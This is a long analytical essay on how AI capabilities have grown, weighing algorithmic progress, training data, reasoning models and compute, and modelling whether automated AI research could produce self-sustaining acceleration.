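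Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts most of this account. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He also offers two explanations for why the Chinchilla correction took until 2022: the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and finding it required a series of expensive runs. Either explanation would make the date of the correction depend on compute.

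He thinks other kinds of progress are important but don't add up to a steady exponential trend. Techniques for handling long texts matter a lot, though he can't say how much. Fitting software to particular chips takes constant work, but the gains are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Training for reasoning or with human feedback gives models abilities that are hard to express as a saving in compute.

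Byrnes uses these distinctions to question Dario Amodei's guess that algorithmic gains amount to a factor of about 4 a year, which he suspects involves double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers have achieved a 1.5-fold gain, but the company has only returned to its old efficiency, now with more chips. Anyone who counts both this gain and the new chips counts the gain twice. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, says he is still unsure what Amodei meant.

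As a check, he looks at nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold fall might be the product of factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100 over seven years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

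Several readers disputed Byrnes's estimates. One objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, and that a newer optimiser, Muon, alone was worth a factor of 2. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers only the period up to mid-2023, which excludes Muon and much else on the list. The reader who objected also gave figures that supported Byrnes on another point. Large training runs used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity from 2019 to 2025, so engineers have mostly been keeping chip use steady as clusters grew. After the first round of comments, Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5 times to 10 times.

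Another reply is that the 2024 estimate used many models from after 2018, trained with different amounts of compute. If newer models had done no better than older ones with the same compute, the statistics should have shown no progress, whatever the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs. This is correct in principle, but the newer models in the data were usually also the larger ones, as the reader who raised the point acknowledged. With so few exceptions, a statistical model can't reliably separate the effect of a steeper scaling curve from that of progress over time.

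### Better data as a rival explanation

Epoch AI's Ho suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better data, and considers Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* the best case for this view. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and synthetic text written by other models, and they tailor this data to the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars on data, which would be odd if it made little difference.

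Patel and Han (2026) tested this by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so the modest gain from recipes fits well with the small gains that Gundlach's team found after 2017.

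The combined gain was smaller than the product of the two figures, which is 44. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year, well below the usual estimate of 3 times a year. Patel and Han say their runs were too small to capture gains that depend on scale. They also warn that filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

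Data and scale-dependence may be more compatible than they seem, because they explain different measurements. The 2024 estimate was based on how well models predict a fixed body of text, and Byrnes notes that better training data helps only slightly with that. More recent estimates are mostly based on benchmarks, where well-chosen data raises scores. So the Transformer could account for most of the older figure of 3 times a year, and data could help explain why newer estimates are higher.

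Some of the gains from data also depend on compute, though less obviously. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, so the result looks like a thirtyfold improvement in efficiency, but it was possible only because someone had already trained the large model.

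The gains in the year to February 2026 came without much growth in training compute. This also favours data over scale-dependence as an explanation, because a method whose benefit grows with scale can't account for gains at a constant scale.

### Did researchers look for methods that suit large scale?

Even if Gundlach's team is right about the past, it might not follow that algorithms need growing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers looked for methods suited to the large training runs they expected. A company that expected to train with 1,000 times as much compute in five years had little use for a technique that helped only small models, however good it was. If researchers did search this way, the methods that became standard are a biased sample of those they could have found.

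Epoch AI's Ho doubts that there are many large gains to find at constant compute, because researchers should have found them already. Under the directed-search explanation, researchers could have missed them because the companies with the most talent weren't looking for them. That is only a partial answer, since academic researchers have always had small budgets and good reason to look.

There is some evidence that people make progress on small models when they try. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, and attributes this to algorithmic progress. That is about 2.5 times a year, much faster than the ablations would suggest, for a fixed target that is now very modest. But training time can fall through better use of chips as well as better learning, so the two results aren't directly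 comparable.

According to Josephson, the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale, even though DeepSeek was short of compute. Export controls limited its access to the best chips, and it trained the model with about a tenth of the GPU hours that Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The case is only weak evidence against the idea that scarcity leads researchers towards methods that suit small budgets, because 2.8 million GPU hours is still a very large training run and DeepSeek could expect to have more compute later.

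### If training compute stopped growing

The explanations lead to very different forecasts if the largest training runs stay the same size for five years. If scale-dependent methods produced most past progress, their benefit would stop growing, and only the slow gains from other improvements would continue. By Gundlach's first accounting, those gains came to a factor of 2.6 in eleven years, or 9% a year, which would make efficiency about 1.5 times as high after five years. A new invention could raise efficiency further at any time, but the old trend would no longer be a reason to expect one.

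If progress comes mainly from better data, it continues at first. At the rate Patel and Han measured, a factor of 1.5 a year, efficiency would rise nearly eightfold in five years. They doubt that this can go on indefinitely, because most of the datasets they tested were different selections from the same web crawl. Further progress would depend largely on whether synthetic data can replace new text, which they didn't test.

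The steady-trend assumption instead extends the 2024 estimate of 3 times a year, which gives a total gain of more than 200 times. Directed search implies that progress would slow and then at least partly recover as researchers turned to methods that make better use of a fixed budget. It doesn't predict how long this shift would take or how fast progress would be afterwards, and the leading companies have not yet had to work with a fixed budget for long enough for anyone to estimate either.

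## Reasoning models in 2024: a break in the trend

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first well-known reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Scores on many tests then rose about twice as fast as before, although the largest training runs grew much more slowly than in earlier years. Of the three historical cases, this is the hardest to reconcile with forecasts that extrapolate training compute.

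### How a reasoning model learns

To train a reasoning model, a developer gives an ordinary language model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to produce text like that in the successful attempts and less likely to produce text like that in the failed ones. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. Over many rounds, the model's written working, which researchers call a chain of thought, tends to get longer, and the model starts to check earlier steps and to begin again after a mistake.

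Longer reasoning helps because a Transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before its answer can do about 10,000 times as much calculation as one that answers in a single token, and it can refer back to its intermediate results. A developer can therefore improve answers in two ways, by doing more reinforcement learning before release or by using more computation on each question, which is called inference compute.

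The Chinese company DeepSeek showed both effects in its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME, an American school mathematics contest, at the start of its reinforcement learning and 71.0% at the end. When DeepSeek had the trained model answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%.

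### Ideas that needed a large enough model

Most of this predated 2024. In early 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that a language model solved more problems if its prompt contained a few examples with the steps written out. On a set of school word problems, this raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 18% to 57%. The technique began to help only at around 100 billion parameters; smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had come out in 2020, so models of roughly the right size had existed for a year and a half.

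The training loop also dates from 2022. In STaR, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on those and repeated the process. Trained this way, a model with 6 billion parameters nearly matched one 30 times larger on a test of common-sense questions. But GPT-2 got too few right answers for the method to work, even on simple arithmetic.

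This is good evidence that the method couldn't work until models were larger, though it needed less scale than existed in 2024. STaR worked to some extent on a model far smaller than GPT-4, and o1 came out two and a half years later. A lack of compute explains why nobody could have built a reasoning model in 2019, but it's less clear why nobody released one in 2023.

DeepSeek also tested fairly directly how much model size matters. It applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, which then solved 47.0% of the AIME problems. When DeepSeek instead used distillation, training the same model on solutions written by the much larger R1, the model solved 72.6%. So a model of this size could reason well once it had good examples to copy, but it had trouble discovering how by itself. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going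 beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The test used one reinforcement learning recipe on one small model, and a better recipe might have narrowed the gap.

### The change in the trends

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI fitted a single straight line and a line that bends once to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, when growth rises from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. It did not compare the bend with smooth exponential growth.

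The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, but o1-preview came out in September 2024. This timing counts against attributing the bend to reasoning models. The mismatch may come from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so can represent a sudden jump only as a bend that starts somewhat earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It compares that fit with seven other curves by how well each predicts later data. The separate lines did best, and they show a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on particular measures, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

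Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates a trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On the fitted lines, reasoning models began about 5 points ahead, or roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate.

However, the non-reasoning models made nearly all their gain in the second of the two years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, which held the record a year later, scored 126.5. GPT-4.5 then reached 137.6 in February 2025. The second-year gain of about 11 points a year is closer to the reasoning trend than to the non-reasoning average of 6 points a year. Something besides long chains of thought, perhaps better data, may already have been speeding up progress. Or the flat first year may be partly noise, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score is 9 points wide.

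Time horizons also began to grow faster. METR, the research organisation that introduced the measure, originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled about every four. Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024, just after the release of o1-preview, and estimates that the growth rate increased by 40%.

Epoch AI's April report also found an acceleration in an index of mathematics tests but none in WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The report suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks, though a break would be hard to detect with only a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, so they are not fully independent evidence of an acceleration.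 Progress may have sped up much less on tasks without checkable answers.

The scale of time horizons may also exaggerate the change. William Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the data Epoch AI used, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes and the full o1 had one of 39, so the first reasoning models were just moving past the 2 to 30 minute range. This could explain some of the apparent jump in 2024, but not the growth since then, which has been on longer tasks.

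### The latest measurements and METR's warnings

METR's measurements have become less certain as models have improved. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained why in March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its test suite had few tasks that long, METR had often guessed how long those tasks would take people, and the best models could already do nearly everything in the suite.

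METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. Its title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is what one would expect if reinforcement learning is behind much of the progress, because it is hard to reward a model for good judgement when nobody can quickly check the result.

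Results from real work are less impressive than the benchmarks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is fast progress, but the agents still completed less than half of these tasks, which are much shorter than the 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 in the spring. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between data like these and extrapolations of METR's chart is growing. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and may choose harder ones as the agents improve.

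Progress may have sped up a second time. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, a METR team concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the estimate on Anthropic's own index as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks, that it may overstate the real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

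As Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not causing the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance with research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

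Public models alone give little sign of a second break. Zvi Mowshowitz finds METR's conclusion convincing, but accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public record could be read as a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no change in the rate of progress. The Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly above Epoch AI's figure of 14.

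### Better models without larger training runs

Up to GPT-4, each new generation of GPT models used about 100 times the training compute of the last. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only two or three times as much as GPT-4 and less than GPT-4.5, which used more than 10^26. Yet GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher on the capabilities index. At the rate non-reasoning models were improving, a 12-point gain would have taken two years.

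DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because V3 and R1 share the same base model. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 a month later. The difference of 6.6 points is about a year's progress at the non-reasoning rate, and DeepSeek achieved it without repeating the most expensive part of the training. But R1 uses far more computation for each answer, which makes it more expensive to run.

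Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, estimated in October 2025 how much compute these forms of scaling require. He started with OpenAI's charts for o1, on which the AIME score rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Increasing inference compute by a factor of 100 raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's later models fitted this pattern. The company used about ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and the benefit was about the same as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

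Ord then combined this with earlier estimates of how much inference compute can replace training compute. The table gives his rough figures for an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

| Where the extra compute goes | Increase needed | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 100 times | Once |
| Inference | 1,000 times | Each time the model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times | Once |

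Scaling up reinforcement learning was inexpensive at first because so little was being spent on it. If it costs 1% as much as the initial training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind and that cheap gains from reinforcement learning would end after perhaps one more tenfold increase. Further progress from compute would then come mainly from inference, which would raise running costs.

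On this account, much of the acceleration came from a compute overhang, a stock of computing power larger than a new method needs at first. Companies already had the chips, so they could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning thousands of times in about a year. Forecasters should not expect another such increase with the same method.

The index doesn't show a slowdown yet. The record rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, slightly faster than the trend. This doesn't refute Ord's compute estimates, because companies rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning or inference compute they use, and some of the gains may have come from better data or training methods. But his estimates are also fragile, because they rely heavily on one mathematics contest and on charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on the compute axis.

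### Whether it was a paradigm shift

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had argued that some new paradigm would upset any forecast that extrapolated compute. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), a review of Cotra's 2020 forecast, Scott Alexander says that no such shift has occurred. He calls the 2024 change "interesting and relevant", but not the paradigm-busting insight he understood Yudkowsky to be predicting. It affected time horizons, which Cotra's model did not track, and he thinks it was probably too small to matter in a forecast spanning many orders of magnitude of compute.

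One commenter on LessWrong argues that this is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Progress sped up even though training compute grew far less between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between earlier generations, so the relationship the forecast depended on had changed. The commenter concedes that reasoning models don't feel like as big a shift as the move to Transformers. Another commenter sides with Alexander about the forecast. He thinks the change gave the field about two years of progress almost free, but can't replace growth in training compute for long, because extra inference soon costs more than hiring a person.

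Alexander is right that much has stayed the same. Reasoning models are still Transformers that first learn to predict text, and since September 2024 their scores have risen along a fairly straight line. His argument about size is weaker, because a change can be small next to the whole distance to AGI and still make a forecast for the next three years badly wrong. Someone who extended Epoch AI's earlier trend of 8 points a year forward from April 2024 would have expected a score of 150 in about early 2027, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025.

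Reasoning models probably qualify as a breakthrough in mathematics and programming, because the older method had not reached the same capabilities at any affordable scale. GPT-4.5, a very large model of the older kind, scored 5 points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. Reasoning models don't clearly qualify as a breakthrough for tasks that depend on judgement. Yudkowsky did not specify how large a change would count, so his prediction can't settle the matter either.

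### What each view of breakthroughs explains

The compute-led view explains the precursors well. Step-by-step prompting did nothing for small models, GPT-2 was too weak for STaR, and a large model discovered better reasoning than a small one could. It explains what happened next less well, because progress sped up while growth in the largest training runs slowed. Its defenders can correctly reply that compute for reinforcement learning and inference was growing enormously, but a forecaster in early 2024 would have needed to know in advance that those kinds of compute were about to matter. Alexander's expectation that companies turn to a new paradigm after the old one stalls doesn't fit the dates very well either. OpenAI released o1-preview more than five months before GPT-4.5, though the company may have seen disappointing results internally before then.

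Progress didn't stall, and the main ideas behind reasoning models had been public since 2022. This counts against the bottleneck view, which predicts a stall until a new idea arrives. The uneven results fit the view better, since the lack of a good way to reward judgement may be a bottleneck that more compute won't remove.

The acceleration view allows for a rise in the rate of progress that compute trends don't predict, and the change in 2024 is the best example so far. The size and character of the change fit the view less well, because the initial jump was equivalent to months of progress rather than decades, and the method built on language models that took a lot of compute to train. Byrnes expects a new paradigm that needs very little training compute.

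The assumption of a steady trend fits the 2024 break worst. If algorithmic progress had a fixed rate, slower growth in training compute should have slowed overall progress. Modellers can make the assumption fit by counting inference compute as an input or by restarting the trend in September 2024, but nobody knew to do either before the break.

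## How much compute the research itself needs

Discovering a method can take far less compute than benefiting from it. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017. By Barnett's estimate, training all the models in the paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. The largest training runs now use more than two million times as much, and most of the Transformer's advantage over older designs seems to appear only at large scale. If other breakthroughs are like this, a shortage of compute reduces what developers gain from them but doesn't delay their discovery. If discovery requires large experiments, a shortage also delays the breakthroughs, even when AI systems do the research.

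### What published innovations cost to develop

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, started from two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in detail. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the initial training on text) that these models or their direct predecessors use. They include network designs, ways of preparing text, and software for dividing a training run among many chips. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some innovations need many chips for a short time.

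Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. These often perform the same calculation more efficiently, so a researcher can check them without training a whole model. They may still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for large-scale training, took almost no operations, but its developers tested it on machines nearly 600 times as fast as the one used to develop the Transformer.

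Among the other innovations, the number of operations used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Computing power per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. The compute used in the largest training runs grew faster, by a factor of about five a year. Relative to those runs, the experiments behind a typical innovation shrank by about half each year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers can make discoveries only in experiments close to the size of the best models.

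Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have stayed within a cap on compute. About half used no more operations than the training of GPT-2, and about half needed no more than eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that leading companies bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024. He thinks these figures overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. But if the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level could slow research.

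The half of the innovations that would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap did not necessarily produce half of the progress, because Gundlach's team traced most of the gain to two innovations, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The Transformer would have fitted easily under the cap, but the Chinchilla correction might not have, if Byrnes is right that it took a series of expensive runs.

The catalogue also leaves out much of the compute that research uses. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and other people often run the later experiments that show a method still helps in large models. Barnett excluded everything after pretraining, so his data don't cover the methods behind reasoning models. His totals are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on what they needed, because they might have made the same discoveries with less.

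### Sutskever's argument from three breakthroughs

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that research needs some compute but probably not the largest amount available. AlexNet used two GPUs. No experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he estimated were equivalent to perhaps two of today's. He added that o1's reasoning was arguably not especially compute-heavy either.

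He thinks compute used to matter more. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but only enough compute for demonstrations too small to convince anyone. Compute has since grown so much that proving an idea may not require much more of it, and the field now has "more companies than ideas". If he is right, the compute-led view was correct about AlexNet but won't help much in predicting the next breakthrough, which will depend on somebody having the idea.

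Patel objected that researchers adopted the Transformer because it kept working at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI would recognise the next Transformer among, say, 50 ideas without its rivals' compute. Sutskever answered that SSI's $3 billion goes further than it seems to, since other companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. He also thought that a company trying something different doesn't need the maximum scale to prove that it works. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

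Sutskever has an obvious interest in this answer, and even $3 billion is a great deal of money for small experiments. His examples are also all successes, so they leave out the compute spent on ideas that failed. The o1 example also omits the compute used to train the base model. STaR, an early version of the same training loop, didn't work on GPT-2, so the discovery, though it took little compute itself, depended on someone having already trained a larger model.

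### Methods that small experiments might miss

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, according to whether their gains grow with scale. If the best ideas are compute-dependent and do little for small models, researchers who run only small experiments may discard them.

They first estimated gains from published results and then tested some of the methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps a model with the new method took to match the final loss of one without it. A method that needed half the steps had a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

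| Method | Class | Gain from published results | Measured, 50 million parameters | Measured, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
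| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode the order of the tokens, helped both models. FlashAttention rearranges a calculation to suit a GPU's memory, which made training 1.3 to 1.5 times faster without reducing the number of operations.

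In his presentation of this work for Epoch AI, co-author Henry Josephson wrote that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop as well as to validate, and that compute-dependent methods account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain. He doesn't explain the 99%. If the published estimates in the table multiply, and shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale as Gundlach's team did, the compute-dependent methods account for 86% to 89%. That is still most of the gain, but it doesn't show that anyone needed large experiments to find these methods. According to the paper itself, researchers may often identify them in small experiments.

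The Transformer is a poor example of a method that looks useless at small scale, because a large advantage was visible from the start, even if it grew later. Sanderson and colleagues estimate an advantage of at least 20 times from translation results in the original paper, where the Transformer used only 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

The tests on small models are weak evidence for dividing methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. The models differ in size by only about a factor of two, and training stopped long before either could reach its best performance. The headline result for compute-independent methods, a combined gain of about 3.5 times, falls to 1.8 times in the larger model, so the gain depends on scale, at least over this range. Some of the reported gains are also inconsistent with the reported losses. In the larger model, both attention methods reached a lower loss than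 the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

A reader who replied to Josephson on LessWrong argued that the important question is whether researchers can use small runs to predict what will work in large ones, not which class a method belongs to. The Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all came from experiments of about 10^19 FLOP, some seven orders of magnitude below today's largest runs. On this view, a method that gains more at scale can still be easy to find if the gain follows a curve that researchers can extrapolate.

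This answers the claim about discovery well, but extrapolation sometimes fails. OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and text was an extrapolation, and it was wrong. Forethought cites a more recent result that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it. So small runs can supply plenty of candidate methods, but a company may still need large runs to choose between them.

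### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Suppose a company doubles its research staff without buying any chips. The new researchers might make up for the lack of additional compute by designing experiments more carefully and discarding bad ideas earlier. But if every idea needs a test of a certain size, they would spend most of their time waiting for chips to become free.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute and the company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed eventually achieves almost nothing. At zero, the company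 needs them in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and analysed them in two ways.

In the first estimate, the input is simply research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so if the relative price of staff doubled, a company would use about six times as much compute per researcher. If this estimate is right, labour could replace a lot of compute.

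The second version uses the number of experiments close in size to the latest models as the input. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet staff's share of spending still fell. The estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, adding researchers without running more large experiments would achieve nothing.

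Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models.

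### Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips

This question becomes more important if AI systems can do all the work of human researchers. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more copies of those systems, which could find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu describe this with

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of algorithms, K is research compute, L is research labour, and F combines the two into research effort. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work.

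Once research is automated, labour L grows with A. If labour and compute are substitutes, research effort F eventually grows in proportion to A, and progress becomes explosive if φ + λ is greater than 1. If they are complements, a fixed amount of compute K caps F, and progress becomes explosive only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion alone.

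A ceiling can still be high. The table shows how much research effort rises if compute stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times as many researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson uses the 0.83 case and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. In the discussion of that paper, he accepts an argument that even this may be too pessimistic, because the ratio of labour to compute has changed by orders of magnitude over the years without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. He adds that the argument is weaker if research depends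 on near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, gives another reason to doubt that fixed hardware means a fixed number of experiments. Better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that better algorithms also improve the frontier model, so a company can run more experiments at the old frontier's standard, but no more at the standard of the new one. In their model, automated researchers could still get more useful experiments from the same chips if they became steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones.

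### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues derive a condition for progress to keep accelerating without growth in human labour or compute. The condition is that the product of three quantities must be greater than 1.

The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes this quantity 1. The second is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is the number of index points that better algorithms add. They put it at 6.5 for each unit on a natural logarithmic scale, or about 15 points for a tenfold gain in efficiency. The condition is therefore

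1 × (extra research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

and each additional point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

To estimate the actual increase, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, compounded, which is well below the threshold.

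The 9% is probably too high for the whole period, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the figure would be about 4%. But the average may hide a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

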